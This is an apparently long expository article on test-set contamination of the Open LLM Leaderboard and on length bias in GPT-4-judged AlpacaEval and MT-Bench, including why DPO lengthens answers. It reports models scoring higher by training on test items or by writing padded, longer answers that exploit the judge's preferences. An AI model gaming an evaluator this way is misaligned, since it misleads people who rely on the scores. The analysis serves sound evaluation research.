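| trinity-v1 | merge of Mistral 7B fine-tunes | 0.95 |
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | merge of Mistral 7B fine-tunes | 0.99 |
| Yi-34B | base model | 0.94 |
| una-xaberius-34b | fine-tune from the Yi-34B family | 0.99 |

Either Mistral AI had GSM8K questions in its training data, or the tool gives high scores to any model trained on similar school mathematics problems. Either way, the 0.95 score does not show that the people who made trinity-v1 or its parent models added anything improper.

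This is also why using the tool requires knowing a model's lineage. When the reference is Llama 7B, as in the original setup, everything Mistral AI's training added to Mistral 7B counts against each of its fine-tunes. In theory, using Mistral 7B as the reference instead focuses the comparison on what the fine-tuning added. But trinity-v1 scored 0.95 on GSM8K with its own base model as the reference, so the base model's high score had not cancelled out. Yeyito thought that a contaminated model could test positive even against a contaminated reference.

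A participant in *Discussion thread* raised a more general worry about false alarms. Shi and colleagues had tried their method on 200 contaminated and 200 clean cases, but clean cases might be far more common on a real leaderboard. Suppose a test flags 90% of contaminated models and 10% of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models are contaminated, nine out of ten flagged models are contaminated. If only 50 are contaminated, the test flags 45 of them and 95 clean models, so about two thirds of the flagged models are clean. The participant added that the researchers had put the contaminated text in the last stage of training, where it is probably easiest to detect.

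Low contamination scores did not settle disputes. In January 2024 a DPO-tuned model with 72 billion parameters took first place with an average of 78.55. A user who tried it found it about as good as an old 65-billion-parameter Llama, and so suspected contamination. The new model's makers replied in *New Leader!* that its contamination scores were 0.47 on GSM8K and 0.44 on TruthfulQA, well under the threshold.

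### Flagging

Hugging Face responded to the December list by flagging the models on it. A flagged model stayed on the site, but the leaderboard hid it unless a visitor chose to see flagged models. The leaderboard's source code listed each flagged model's name next to a link to the thread that explained the reason, as shown in a change by Habib, *flag model*.

Users immediately asked for tests of all past and future models. A maintainer replied that the tool needed the probabilities a model assigns to individual tokens, which the leaderboard had not saved. Testing everything would have meant running thousands of models again. Yeyito ran a public version that could handle models with up to 10.7 billion parameters, but stopped because it cost too much.

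A user suggested requiring developers to declare the parents of every model, so that the maintainers could do less work by testing a few popular ancestors and applying the results to all their descendants. The maintainers liked the idea but had no good way to force people to declare parents or training sets. They required a licence and a model card of a minimum length, and otherwise depended on users to report suspect models one at a time.

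This made flagging uneven. For example, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, the user rishiraj recounts asking the maintainers to look at Marcoroni-7B-v3 while other developers were merging it. The model's owner then deleted it. Hugging Face didn't usually flag deleted models, so Marcoroni-7B-v3 was never flagged, and its descendants remained on the leaderboard. One of its grandparents, una-cybertron-7b-v2, wasn't flagged either, although version 3 was and rishiraj said the two versions shared a dataset.

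Reports based on lineage also affected open developers most, because listing a model's parents gave others the means to flag it. Developers who listed none were fairly safe unless a maintainer ran the tool. Labonne, whose Marcoro14 came from Marcoroni-7B-v3, nevertheless wrote in rishiraj's thread that all these models, including his own, should be flagged. He said he was embarrassed to have spread contaminated models and had begun to rebuild his merges from cleaner parents.

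The worst dispute involved fblgit, the user who made una-cybertron. He attributed his models' high scores to a method called UNA (Uniform Neural Alignment) and would not publish its code. In Hugging Face's *[FLAG] fblgit/una-xaberius-34b-v1beta*, users accused him of training on test data. The maintainers ran the tool on una-xaberius-34b, got 0.99 on GSM8K and flagged the model. He replied that UNA added no training data. He then ran the tool on the models he had started from and got 0.94.

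This was a fair point, and the maintainers agreed, but they kept the flag. Some users wanted Hugging Face to flag every descendant of Yi-34B or none. Others thought developers should answer for whatever their parent models contained, since otherwise anyone could pass a contaminated model through a second account and plead ignorance. The second view makes sense if a flag describes a score, but much less if it is an accusation against a person, as most people in the thread took it to be.

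### Which scores had risen

There was another way to look for contamination that needed no tool at all. The user in Hugging Face's *Brainstorming* thread who had compared Mistral 7B with the best of its fine-tunes on each test listed these gains:

| Test | Best gain over Mistral 7B, in points |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | +35.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +30.6 |
| ARC | +13.1 |
| HellaSwag | +5.1 |
| Winogrande | +4.2 |
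| MMLU | +1.1 |

The user thought the culprits were obvious, understandably, because the two largest gains are on the two tests whose questions, or paraphrases of similar questions, were circulating in popular training sets. These gains are also far too large to result from picking the luckiest of many attempts.

Some of the pattern arises because some benchmarks left less room for improvement than others. The best fine-tunes scored about 88 on HellaSwag, where people score about 95, so a 30-point gain was impossible. But MMLU scores hardly changed, even though they were around 65 and had plenty of room to rise.

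But a fine-tune trained on no test questions would probably show the same pattern, with its largest gains on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. A few hours of fine-tuning teach few of the facts that MMLU tests. A base model may know the arithmetic in GSM8K but lay out its steps badly, and worked examples can quickly teach it to do better. Preference data that reward truthful answers train a model against common falsehoods, even with every TruthfulQA question removed. To tell whether contamination caused the gains, someone would have had to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the gains held up.

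A user called Phil337 estimated that the averages were 5 to 8 points too high. He thought that small boosts from accidental overlap added up as people merged and retuned models. His example was CatPPT, a carefully made 7B merge with an average of 72.3, almost level with the much larger Mixtral Instruct at 72.6. He put CatPPT's true score at about 67. These figures rest on his private tests, and there is no reason why the boosts should add up, since a merge of two models that have both learned the TruthfulQA questions doesn't gain from them twice. His comparison of the models was better supported, because he found that Mixtral answered most of his hard questions and the Mistral merges answered almost none.

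### Rephrased problems and training sets

Unlike TruthfulQA, GSM8K comes with a training set. MetaMath, a dataset of mathematics problems made by rewriting existing ones, drew heavily on that set, and many Mistral merges descended from models trained on MetaMath. A maintainer concluded in December that all models trained on MetaMath were probably contaminated on GSM8K, at least in part, because the dataset contains rephrased GSM8K prompts.

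One of MetaMath's developers objected in Yeyito's thread. He wrote that every problem came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection, and none from the test sets. The project had published its data and code, so others could verify this. If he was right, the maintainer had confused a dataset's training set with its test set.

The user who opened the Brainstorming discussion accepted MetaMath as a way to teach a skill, but thought it wrong to train on problems that differed from test problems only in their numbers. A training set may contain such near-copies without anyone intending it. Even without them, a model trained on thousands of variants of GSM8K problems has had practice for that test that other models have not. Its score is a good guide to how it will do on similar problems, but a less reliable measure of its general mathematical ability.

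By January the maintainers had written in *Discussion thread* that rephrasing a test question was probably not contamination, but that keeping the same sentence and spelling out the numbers probably was. They expected to have to go through GSM8K by hand.

Smaug-72B went further in its use of training sets. In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) turned the training sets of ARC and HellaSwag into preference pairs, with the correct answer as the chosen one and a wrong answer as the rejected one. For mathematics, they used MetaMath and made the rejected solution by changing the result of a step in the correct one. When two answers are nearly identical, as in these mathematics pairs, ordinary DPO can lower the probability of both, because its loss depends only on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Their version adds a penalty whenever the chosen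 answer is less likely than under the reference model.

Smaug-72B became the first open model to average more than 80 on the leaderboard. It was not contaminated by the maintainers' definition, as long as the training and test sets did not overlap. However, it had been trained on the same kinds of question that three of the six tests use. Someone asked in *Discussion thread* whether it was fair to train on the training sets of the leaderboard's tests, and nobody there answered. Using these datasets was sensible for research into the new loss function, because they have reliable right and wrong answers, but it made the average harder to interpret as a ranking of models for general use.

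### Turdus

A small experiment at the Berlin University of the Arts complicated things further. Daniel Hromada took about 1,200 Winogrande items, altered them slightly and used them for DPO on NeuralMarcoro14-7B, a tuned version of Labonne's Marcoro14. After two passes through the data he had a model that he described in *UDKai_Garrulus* as "intentionally contaminated", and which he said was the first 7B model to average over 75. A single pass gave a second model, Turdus. Hromada (2024), in *udkai_Turdus*, compared it with its parent on the five tests other than Winogrande:

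| Test | NeuralMarcoro14-7B | Turdus |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 |

Winogrande tests whether a model can tell which of two things a sentence refers to, so it is odd that practice on it should help with ARC's science questions. Turdus did answer 23 more of ARC's 1,172 questions correctly, but it also got 40 more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems wrong, and the average of the five scores rose by only 0.2 points.

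In *so whats the hypothesis?*, a thread that fblgit opened, Hromada suggested two explanations. The training might have improved how the model relates words to each other, or it might have exploited the way the Harness marks answers. The second is plausible, since ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande all reward a model for giving more probability to one fixed text than to another, and DPO on pairs of short answers trains a model to do that. The score on GSM8K, where the model has to write, got worse. Another user preferred the first explanation and proposed a good control, training the same way on new Winogrande-style items that are not in the test. If the ARC score rose just as much, leaked answers could not be the cause. Nobody in the thread reported trying it.

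Hromada asked the maintainers whether gains on three unrelated tests counted as contamination. The answer in *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)* was that training on lightly reworded test items is contamination, while a better score after training on unrelated data is welcome transfer learning. By this rule, Turdus was contaminated on Winogrande, but its ARC score was legitimate. But a flag applied to the whole model. On the page for Turdus, Hromada asked readers to consider its slightly higher average on the other five tests before they reported the model.

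Other developers had already merged both models, even though Hromada had labelled them openly. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7B model ranked above Labonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B now appeared to be contaminated, several of them through Turdus or Garrulus. One was Marcoroni-7b-DPO-Merge, the January merge with an average of 74.9. Another user complained in the thread that he had reported Turdus two days earlier and nothing had happened. The maintainers then flagged the models on MichaelKarpe's list.

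### Whether a contaminated model is a bad model

Many people liked the flagged models. One user who wrote fantasy stories with them preferred go-bruins-v2.1.1 to every other model he had tried, including some nearly three times its size. Another praised its grasp of humour and of the feelings of people in a dialogue. Phil337, who wanted such models off the default view, found that the merges had fewer blind spots than their parent models but were worse at logic and code. He guessed that a flagged model with an average of 75 should have scored about 66, which he still considered very good for its size.

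None of this is strong evidence, because it comes from a few people who used private prompts and no blind comparison. But it fits the maintainers' view that a contaminated model could still be useful. Training on the TruthfulQA questions does not make a model worse at telling a story, and the maintainers explained to fblgit that a flag meant only that a model's scores were dubious.

A model trained without the test questions could rank dozens of places below a contaminated merge that was no better, and readers who trusted the ranking would never find the clean model. Rishiraj named OpenChat-3.5-0106 as one at risk of being overlooked this way. Some users feared that if Hugging Face flagged every model with a suspicious score, it might also have to remove Yi-34B and other strong base models, leaving the leaderboard of little use.

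The maintainers hoped to have an acceptable detection method by the end of March 2024. They later put the work on hold while they released a new evaluation library, and flagging still depended on user reports. Fblgit and Labonne disagreed on most points, but both thought that the tests were the problem and that GSM8K should be dropped. Labonne also wanted to drop TruthfulQA, and Hugging Face replaced both tests in June 2024.

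## Winter 2023–24: longer answers score higher on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

DPO models scored very well on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench that winter. Neither benchmark has a list of right answers that could leak into a preference dataset, but people suspected that longer answers were raising the scores. GPT-4, the judge, tended to score longer answers higher, and DPO often made models write longer ones, for reasons that researchers worked out in March 2024. Two research groups had published evidence of the judge's tendency by June 2023, before most of these models existed.

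### Padded lists and varied words

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding any information, and put the reworded items in front of the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge model then compared the padded answer with the original.

One of these answers explained the central dogma of molecular biology, and the padded version defined transcription and translation twice each. GPT-3.5 chose the padded version as more comprehensive, while GPT-4 detected the repetition and chose the shorter answer. Over the whole set, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

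GPT-4's 8.7% failure rate is two answers out of 23, too few to show that it is nearly immune, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The attack was also crude because it repeated lists, which developers don't train models to do. A tuned model is more likely to add another example, some background or a caveat, which a judge can't dismiss as repetition.

In the same month, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate on version 1 of AlpacaEval and the average number of unique tokens in its answers. The models were versions of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on a dozen instruction datasets, one at a time, and on two mixtures of them. This result was harder to dismiss because repeating a list adds few unique tokens, so the measure picks up long answers with varied wording, which are closer to what a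 tuned model writes.

The pattern already appears in the training data. The table lists six of the datasets, with their average answer length in tokens and the scores of the models trained on them.

| Training data | Answer length | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 31 | 3.2 | 50.6 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 21.9 | 45.0 |
| Dolly | 91 | 13.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
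| Open Assistant 1 | 213 | 58.1 | 43.3 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 70.5 | 49.3 |

Across all 12 datasets, the correlation between answer length and win rate is 0.91. The model trained on Flan V2 had the highest MMLU score of the 12 and the lowest win rate.

Data quality may explain some of this, since ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca contain answers from strong OpenAI models and may be better training data as well as longer. Open Assistant is a useful check because people wrote its answers. Training on it still produced a win rate of 58.1, but an MMLU score only one point above that of the untuned LLaMA-13B. Wang and colleagues did not believe that GPT-4 was merely counting unique tokens, given how well it does on other tasks, but warned that its preferences could hide differences in ability.

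They also had 18 researchers and students assess four models on 332 instructions. These assessments mostly agreed with GPT-4's, but GPT-4 gave a 7B model trained on a mixture of human and GPT data a higher win rate than a 65B model trained only on human-written data (48.6% against 43.4%), while the annotators found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. The comparison isn't exact, because the annotators rated acceptability rather than preference and their guidelines counted repetition against an answer. Still, it suggests that GPT-4 could prefer the weaker of two models.

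All of these models were fine-tuned with SFT alone, so the effect did not require DPO. Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion more directly in *Long Is More for Alignment*, where SFT on long answers alone raised scores.

### DPO models and their answer lengths

Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, was the first large DPO model with scores and answer lengths published together. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 at three sizes and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback and Zephyr's settings. DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 73.9 to 85.1 at 7B, from 78.9 to 89.5 at 13B and from 86.6 to 95.1 at 70B. MMLU scores changed by half a point or less at every size.

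At 7B, the average Tülu 2 answer grew 15% with DPO, from 1,248 to 1,437 characters, which seems too small an increase to account for 11 points alone. Scores can also rise without longer answers. The 13B model without DPO scored 5 points more than the 7B model without DPO, and its answers were shorter, at 1,034 characters. Tülu 2 is therefore a fairly mild case of longer answers scoring higher. DPO seems to have changed something else about the answers that GPT-4 scored higher, though its scores alone can't establish whether people would also prefer the change.

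DPO lowered the score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in 11 languages, by 13.5 points at 13B and by 17.8 at 70B. AlpacaEval could not measure this drop because its instructions are in English.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a more extreme case. A model fine-tuned from Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them itself, and DPO then trained it on pairs of high- and low-graded answers. The first of the three rounds was supervised training, and the other two used DPO. The scores below are raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) lists with the answer lengths.

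| Round | Training | Raw win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT | 9.94 | 1,092 |
| 2 | DPO on round 1's answers | 15.38 | 1,552 |
| 3 | DPO on round 2's answers | 20.44 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, and the answers became more than twice as long. The last round of training lengthened answers by 1,000 characters and raised the win rate by 5 points, while the round before it had raised the win rate slightly more and added 460 characters. The win rate improved on most kinds of instruction but not on mathematics or logical reasoning. This pattern would be expected if the model had learned to present what it knew at greater length, but equally if training had brought out knowledge the model already had, which is how the researchers explained it.

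Results like these can't separate length from quality, because both changed at once. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (February 2024) comes closer. In its tournament, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo debated under instructions to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4 Turbo, which had just become AlpacaEval's judge, picked the winners. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with the word count. Because the researchers set the length, the result can't be due to better models writing more. Longer arguments have room for more evidence, but the researchers thought GPT-4 Turbo was choosing them over shorter and more truthful ones.

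### The standings on 19 March 2024

By early 2024 AlpacaEval had more than 120 entries. Dubois and colleagues published part of the leaderboard as it stood on 19 March, with raw win rates and lengths. These are some of the entries, with the ranks they had by raw win rate:

| Rank | Entry | Raw win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 50.0 | 2,049 |
| 2 | Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 34.9 | 2,616 |
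| 3 | Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 33.2 | 2,521 |
| 4 | pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 31.2 | 2,195 |
| 7 | Claude 3 Opus | 29.0 | 1,388 |
| 11 | GPT-4 | 23.6 | 1,365 |
| 29 | GPT-4, version of June 2023 | 15.8 | 1,140 |

Open models held second, third and fourth place, and all three wrote longer answers than the baseline. Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models that month, was seventh. The highest-ranked of the three open models, a 7-billion-parameter model from Snorkel AI, beat GPT-4 by 11.3 points with answers nearly twice as long.

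Weak models had low win rates even when their answers were long. Guanaco-13B averaged 1,774 characters, well above GPT-4's average, and had a win rate of 3.5%. Baichuan-13B-Chat averaged 1,727 characters and had a win rate of 2.0%. GPT-4 Turbo evidently did not score plainly bad answers highly for being long, so length must have mattered mainly when both answers were decent.

Snorkel's score had at least three sources. The first was three rounds of DPO, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, according to *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). PairRM, a small model that ranks answers, supplied the preferences. The second was selection at test time. The model wrote 16 answers to each instruction and PairRM picked one to submit to the judge ("best of 16"), while GPT-4 wrote only one. The third was answer length, which had increased over the rounds of training,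 according to *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*.

Selection is the easiest of these to estimate because another entry, Samba-CoE-v0.2, appeared on the leaderboard both with and without it. Best-of-16 selection raised its raw win rate from 21.8 to 27.0 and the length of its answers from 1,469 to 1,578 characters. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a second estimate, from a 7B model tuned a few months later. The researchers started from OpenChat-3.5-0106 and penalised length in the second and third rounds of DPO.

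| Stage | Raw win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5-0106 | 12.4 | 1,376 |
| Round 1 of DPO, no length penalty | 30.5 | 2,058 |
| Round 3, with a length penalty | 50.3 | 2,045 |
| Round 3, best of 8 | 59.6 | 2,259 |
| Round 3, best of 64 | 63.0 | 2,340 |

Choosing the best of 8 answers added 9.3 points, and going from 8 to 64 added only 3.4 more. If selection added 5 to 9 points to Snorkel's score, the model would have scored roughly 26 to 30 without it, which is still above GPT-4. Part of the gain from selection comes from length, because the chosen answers were longer than average in both cases.

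The effects of DPO and length are harder to separate. In the first round above, the win rate rose by 18 points while the answers grew by half, so either could explain the gain. Between the first round and the third, the win rate rose by another 20 points while the answers became slightly shorter. DPO can therefore improve a raw win rate a great deal without adding length. But this model had a penalty to limit the length of its answers, and Snorkel's answers had kept growing.

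When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model for more detail, its raw win rate rose from 50 to 64, which gives a rough idea of how much length mattered. An effect of that size would account for all of Snorkel's 11-point lead over GPT-4 but not all of its 34.9 score, and the effect was smaller for most of the other models they tried. The most reasonable reading is that DPO and selection made a 7B model competitive with GPT-4 with this judge, and that length helped put it clearly ahead.

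### The case for leaving length alone

AlpacaEval's developers had known about the bias from the start. Their documentation, on Ecosyste.ms, reports that when one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, their GPT-4 judge preferred the longer one 68% of the time and human annotators 64% of the time. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69% and 61%. If people like longer answers almost as much as GPT-4 does, a judge that ignored length would match human preferences less well. Dubois and colleagues give this as their reason for first leaving length uncontrolled.

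AlpacaEval's developers had made some effort to limit the judge's preference for longer answers. With an earlier version of the prompt, the judge agreed with the human majority slightly more often (69.8% of the time against 69.2%) but picked the longer answer in 73% of cases. The developers accepted the lower agreement to bring that figure down to 68%.

*InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalyzed the votes that Zheng and colleagues had collected for MT-Bench and found that answer length correlated strongly with win rate for the human experts as well as for GPT-4. Preferring longer answers can be reasonable. For example, a reader who asks how US states got their names will usually be better off with an answer that covers more states.

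But the human figure comes from only 16 crowd workers, and the developers suspected that it reflected how they had collected the annotations more than what people want. The answers were also short by later standards, because they came from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that stopped every model at 300 tokens, or around 1,200 characters of English. The annotators never compared a 2,600-character answer with a 1,400-character one, which is roughly the choice between Snorkel's model and GPT-4.

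A more basic problem is that even if length predicts which answer wins a comparison, it may not predict which model is better. The longer of two answers is often more complete, but the model that writes the most is often just wordy. The documentation includes a mock judge that always picks the longer answer. It matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, close to the 65.7% for a human annotator. But when the developers used it to rank nine models, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human one, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge's ranking. Nine models give only a rough estimate, but the gap is large.

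The defence also assumes that developers aren't trying to make answers longer. If they aren't, length can be a fair sign of effort or knowledge. It becomes a much poorer sign once a developer can raise a score by training a model to write more, even if the judge's preference for length is no stronger than before. Dubois and colleagues came to accept this after watching people use AlpacaEval as a leaderboard, and concluded that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed.

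The strength of the bias also depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested several newer models on pairs in which one answer had extra filler. Llama and two other judges preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one, although Claude-v1 had been one of the easiest judges to fool in 2023. All of them usually chose the longer answer when it was complete and the other was cut off. The length bias of winter 2023–24 therefore describes the GPT-4 versions that judged the leaderboards at the time, and it may not hold for every judge model.

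### MT-Bench

MT-Bench also used GPT-4 as the judge, but length bias showed up differently there. On AlpacaEval the judge must favour one of two answers, so even a slight preference for the longer one affects the score. In version 1 it could turn a near-tie into a full win. On MT-Bench the judge grades each answer on its own. If GPT-4 would grade two answers at 8 each but slightly prefers the longer one, the longer one wins on AlpacaEval, while both get an 8 on MT-Bench.

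Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the same answers by single grades and by direct comparisons. Leaving ties aside, the two methods picked the same winner 97% of the time. With ties included, agreement fell to 70%, because whole-number grades hide many of GPT-4's small preferences.

Scores also stop at 10, and GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, so a model near its level could gain at most about a point by writing more. A quarter of the questions are on mathematics and coding, where a longer explanation doesn't make up for a wrong result if the judge detects the error. For mathematics problems, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, as the judge, a reference solution to compare against. In a small test, this cut the rate at which it accepted wrong answers from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

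Ivison and colleagues reported both scores for the same models, using version 1 of AlpacaEval:

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench | Length on AlpacaEval, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version of June 2023 | 91.2 | 9.18 | 1,090 |
| Xwin v0.2 | 91.0 | 7.01 | 2,748 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 86.3 | 7.35 | 2,721 |
| Tülu 2 7B with DPO | 85.1 | 6.27 | 1,437 |
| GPT-3.5, version of March 2023 | 83.6 | 7.94 | 838 |
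| Tülu 2 7B | 73.9 | 6.30 | 1,248 |

Xwin, an open chat model, matched GPT-4 on AlpacaEval with answers two and a half times as long, but scored more than 2 points lower on MT-Bench. Zephyr beat GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval but lost to it on MT-Bench. In both cases, the model with shorter answers scored higher on MT-Bench, and most people who had used both models would also have ranked it higher.

DPO raised Tülu 2's AlpacaEval score by 11 points at 7B, but its MT-Bench score barely changed, going from 6.30 to 6.27. With only 160 grades, a real change of a few tenths could easily go unnoticed, and Ivison and colleagues found large gains at 13B and 70B. The 7B result is therefore weak evidence that DPO achieved nothing at that size.

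MT-Bench was also open to length bias, because its grading prompt didn't tell GPT-4 to disregard length. Grading on a scale of 1 to 10 doesn't remove the bias by itself. An older prompt from the Vicuna team had GPT-4 grade two answers side by side on that scale, and AlpacaEval's developers found that it favoured the longer answer 74% of the time, more often than their own judge did. Zephyr was trained with nearly the same DPO recipe as Tülu 2 with DPO, but it scored a full point higher on MT-Bench, and its answers on AlpacaEval were almost twice as long. Part of that one-point gap probably comes from Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B, which is stronger than Tülu 2's Llama 2 7B, and part may come from length.

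## March 2024: why DPO makes answers longer, and the changes to training

GPT-4's preference for long answers could raise the scores of DPO models only because those models wrote long answers. In March 2024 Park and colleagues found that, in two datasets labelled by people, the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers was far too small to explain how much longer DPO made a model's answers. They checked this because a model trained on preference data should learn to write more if people or judge models usually choose the longer of two answers.

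### Twice as long as the data

The first dataset was Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, in which people picked the better of two replies from an assistant. The chosen replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. The second dataset consisted of Reddit posts with short summaries. The chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2.

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on each dataset, first with SFT and then with DPO. They sampled 256 answers to prompts not used in training. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many were longer than almost any answer in the preference pairs. Answers also grew longer as $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, decreased.

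Researchers already had an explanation for why ordinary RLHF makes answers longer. The reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons but then has to score new answers that the language model writes during training. As these answers drift away from the ones in the comparisons, the scores become less reliable, and the language model learns to write longer answers because they score higher. DPO has no separate reward model and generates no answers during training, so this explanation did not obviously apply to it.

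DPO still has an implicit reward, and its derivation makes the trained model the best possible one for that reward. If the model writes long answers, the implicit reward must favour long answers in at least some cases.

Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset. On answers the DPO model had written, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the reward, a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68. The loss compares only answers in the dataset, so the rewards can be about right for 80-token replies while those for 160-token replies are extrapolated.

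*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) supports this account. The researchers used the implicit reward of a DPO model to sort new answers into winners and losers, and the winners were 1,031 characters longer on average. The pairs in UltraFeedback had almost no difference in length. When the researchers added a length term to the reward, the winners were 21 characters shorter on average.

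However, some of this correlation would appear in any fine-tuned model. The log ratio in the implicit reward is a sum over the answer's tokens. When a model writes the answer itself, it mostly picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the reference model does, so each token adds a positive amount on average. If that amount is 0.05, a 100-token answer has a log ratio of about 5 and a 200-token answer one of about 10, even if training had no effect on length. The 30% to 46% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and much weaker than the doubling in answer length.

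### A length penalty in the loss

The remedy that Park and colleagues proposed starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ for every token in the answer:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The exact solution has the same form as before, with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ in place of the reward:

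$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big)\right).$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x).$$

As in ordinary DPO, the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With $u(y)$ for the implicit reward, the loss is

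$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(u(y_w) - u(y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\right].$$

Length-regularized DPO, or R-DPO, adds a term to the loss that attributes part of the preference for a longer answer to its length. The term lowers the loss on pairs whose chosen answer is longer, so the model has less to learn from them.

At the start of training, the margin between the two implicit rewards is zero, so ordinary DPO gives each pair a gradient weight of 0.50. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the new term changes that weight for a pair whose answers differ by 100 tokens. If the chosen answer is longer, the term adds 1 inside the loss's logistic function and the weight falls to $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. If the chosen answer is shorter, the term subtracts 1 and the weight rises to 0.73, which is 2.7 times as much.

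The term also changes the margin needed to reach a given loss. In the example in the first section, DPO reached a loss of 0.474 at a margin of 0.5. With the term, a pair with a longer chosen answer reaches that loss at a margin of −0.5, when the rejected answer still has the higher implicit reward. A pair with a shorter chosen answer needs a margin of 1.5.

For the average pair in the Anthropic data, whose answers differ by 4 tokens, the term only lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.49. It has more effect on the many pairs whose answers differ more in length, since the lengths of both chosen and rejected answers have standard deviations of over 70 tokens.

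The same $\alpha$ can penalize length mildly or severely, depending on $\beta$. If two answers have equal rewards and equal probabilities under the reference model, but one is 100 tokens shorter, then under the formula for the best possible model an $\alpha$ of 0.01 makes the shorter answer 7 times as likely as the longer one when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 22,000 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.1. Real training stops long before it reaches the best possible model, but this dependence on $\beta$ is still a reason not to compare values of $\alpha$ between papers.

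### Scores at equal length

To measure quality, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the chosen answers in the data. At the same $\beta$, the penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. This is a good result because GPT-4 was known to favor longer answers.

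The headline gains of 15% to 20% come instead from comparing models whose answers have the same average length. Ordinary DPO also writes fairly short answers when $\beta$ is 0.5, because this keeps the model close to its starting point. Models trained with the penalty and a lower $\beta$ matched that length, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and close to 15% higher on the summaries. The penalty is therefore a better way to get short answers than a high $\beta$, but it did not reliably beat ordinary DPO with a low $\beta$ on win rate, at least when GPT-4 was the judge.

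These penalised models had also moved further from the reference model than unpenalised models with equally short answers. Answer length therefore does not depend only on how far a model moves, and a developer can limit one without limiting the other.

In one of the paper's sample exchanges, a parent remarks that bathing a one-year-old too often might strip the oils from the child's skin. The ordinary DPO model answers in over 120 words. It agrees, but then recommends washing young children more often, and ends by advising the parent to follow the doctor's recommendation and be careful. The penalised model uses about 40 words to agree, add that frequent baths can cause rashes, and suggest bathing the child only as needed. The researchers picked samples in which their method won, so this isn't a typical case.

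The experiments with the penalty may also explain why DPO, when first tested, reached its best score on the dialogues within a few hundred steps and then stopped improving. Park and colleagues compared an ordinary run with a penalised one over two passes through the data. In the first tenth of the first pass, the ordinary run's answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate peaked. After that, only its answer length and its divergence from the reference model kept rising. The penalised run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than the ordinary run, answers little more than half as long, and less than 40% of the divergence.

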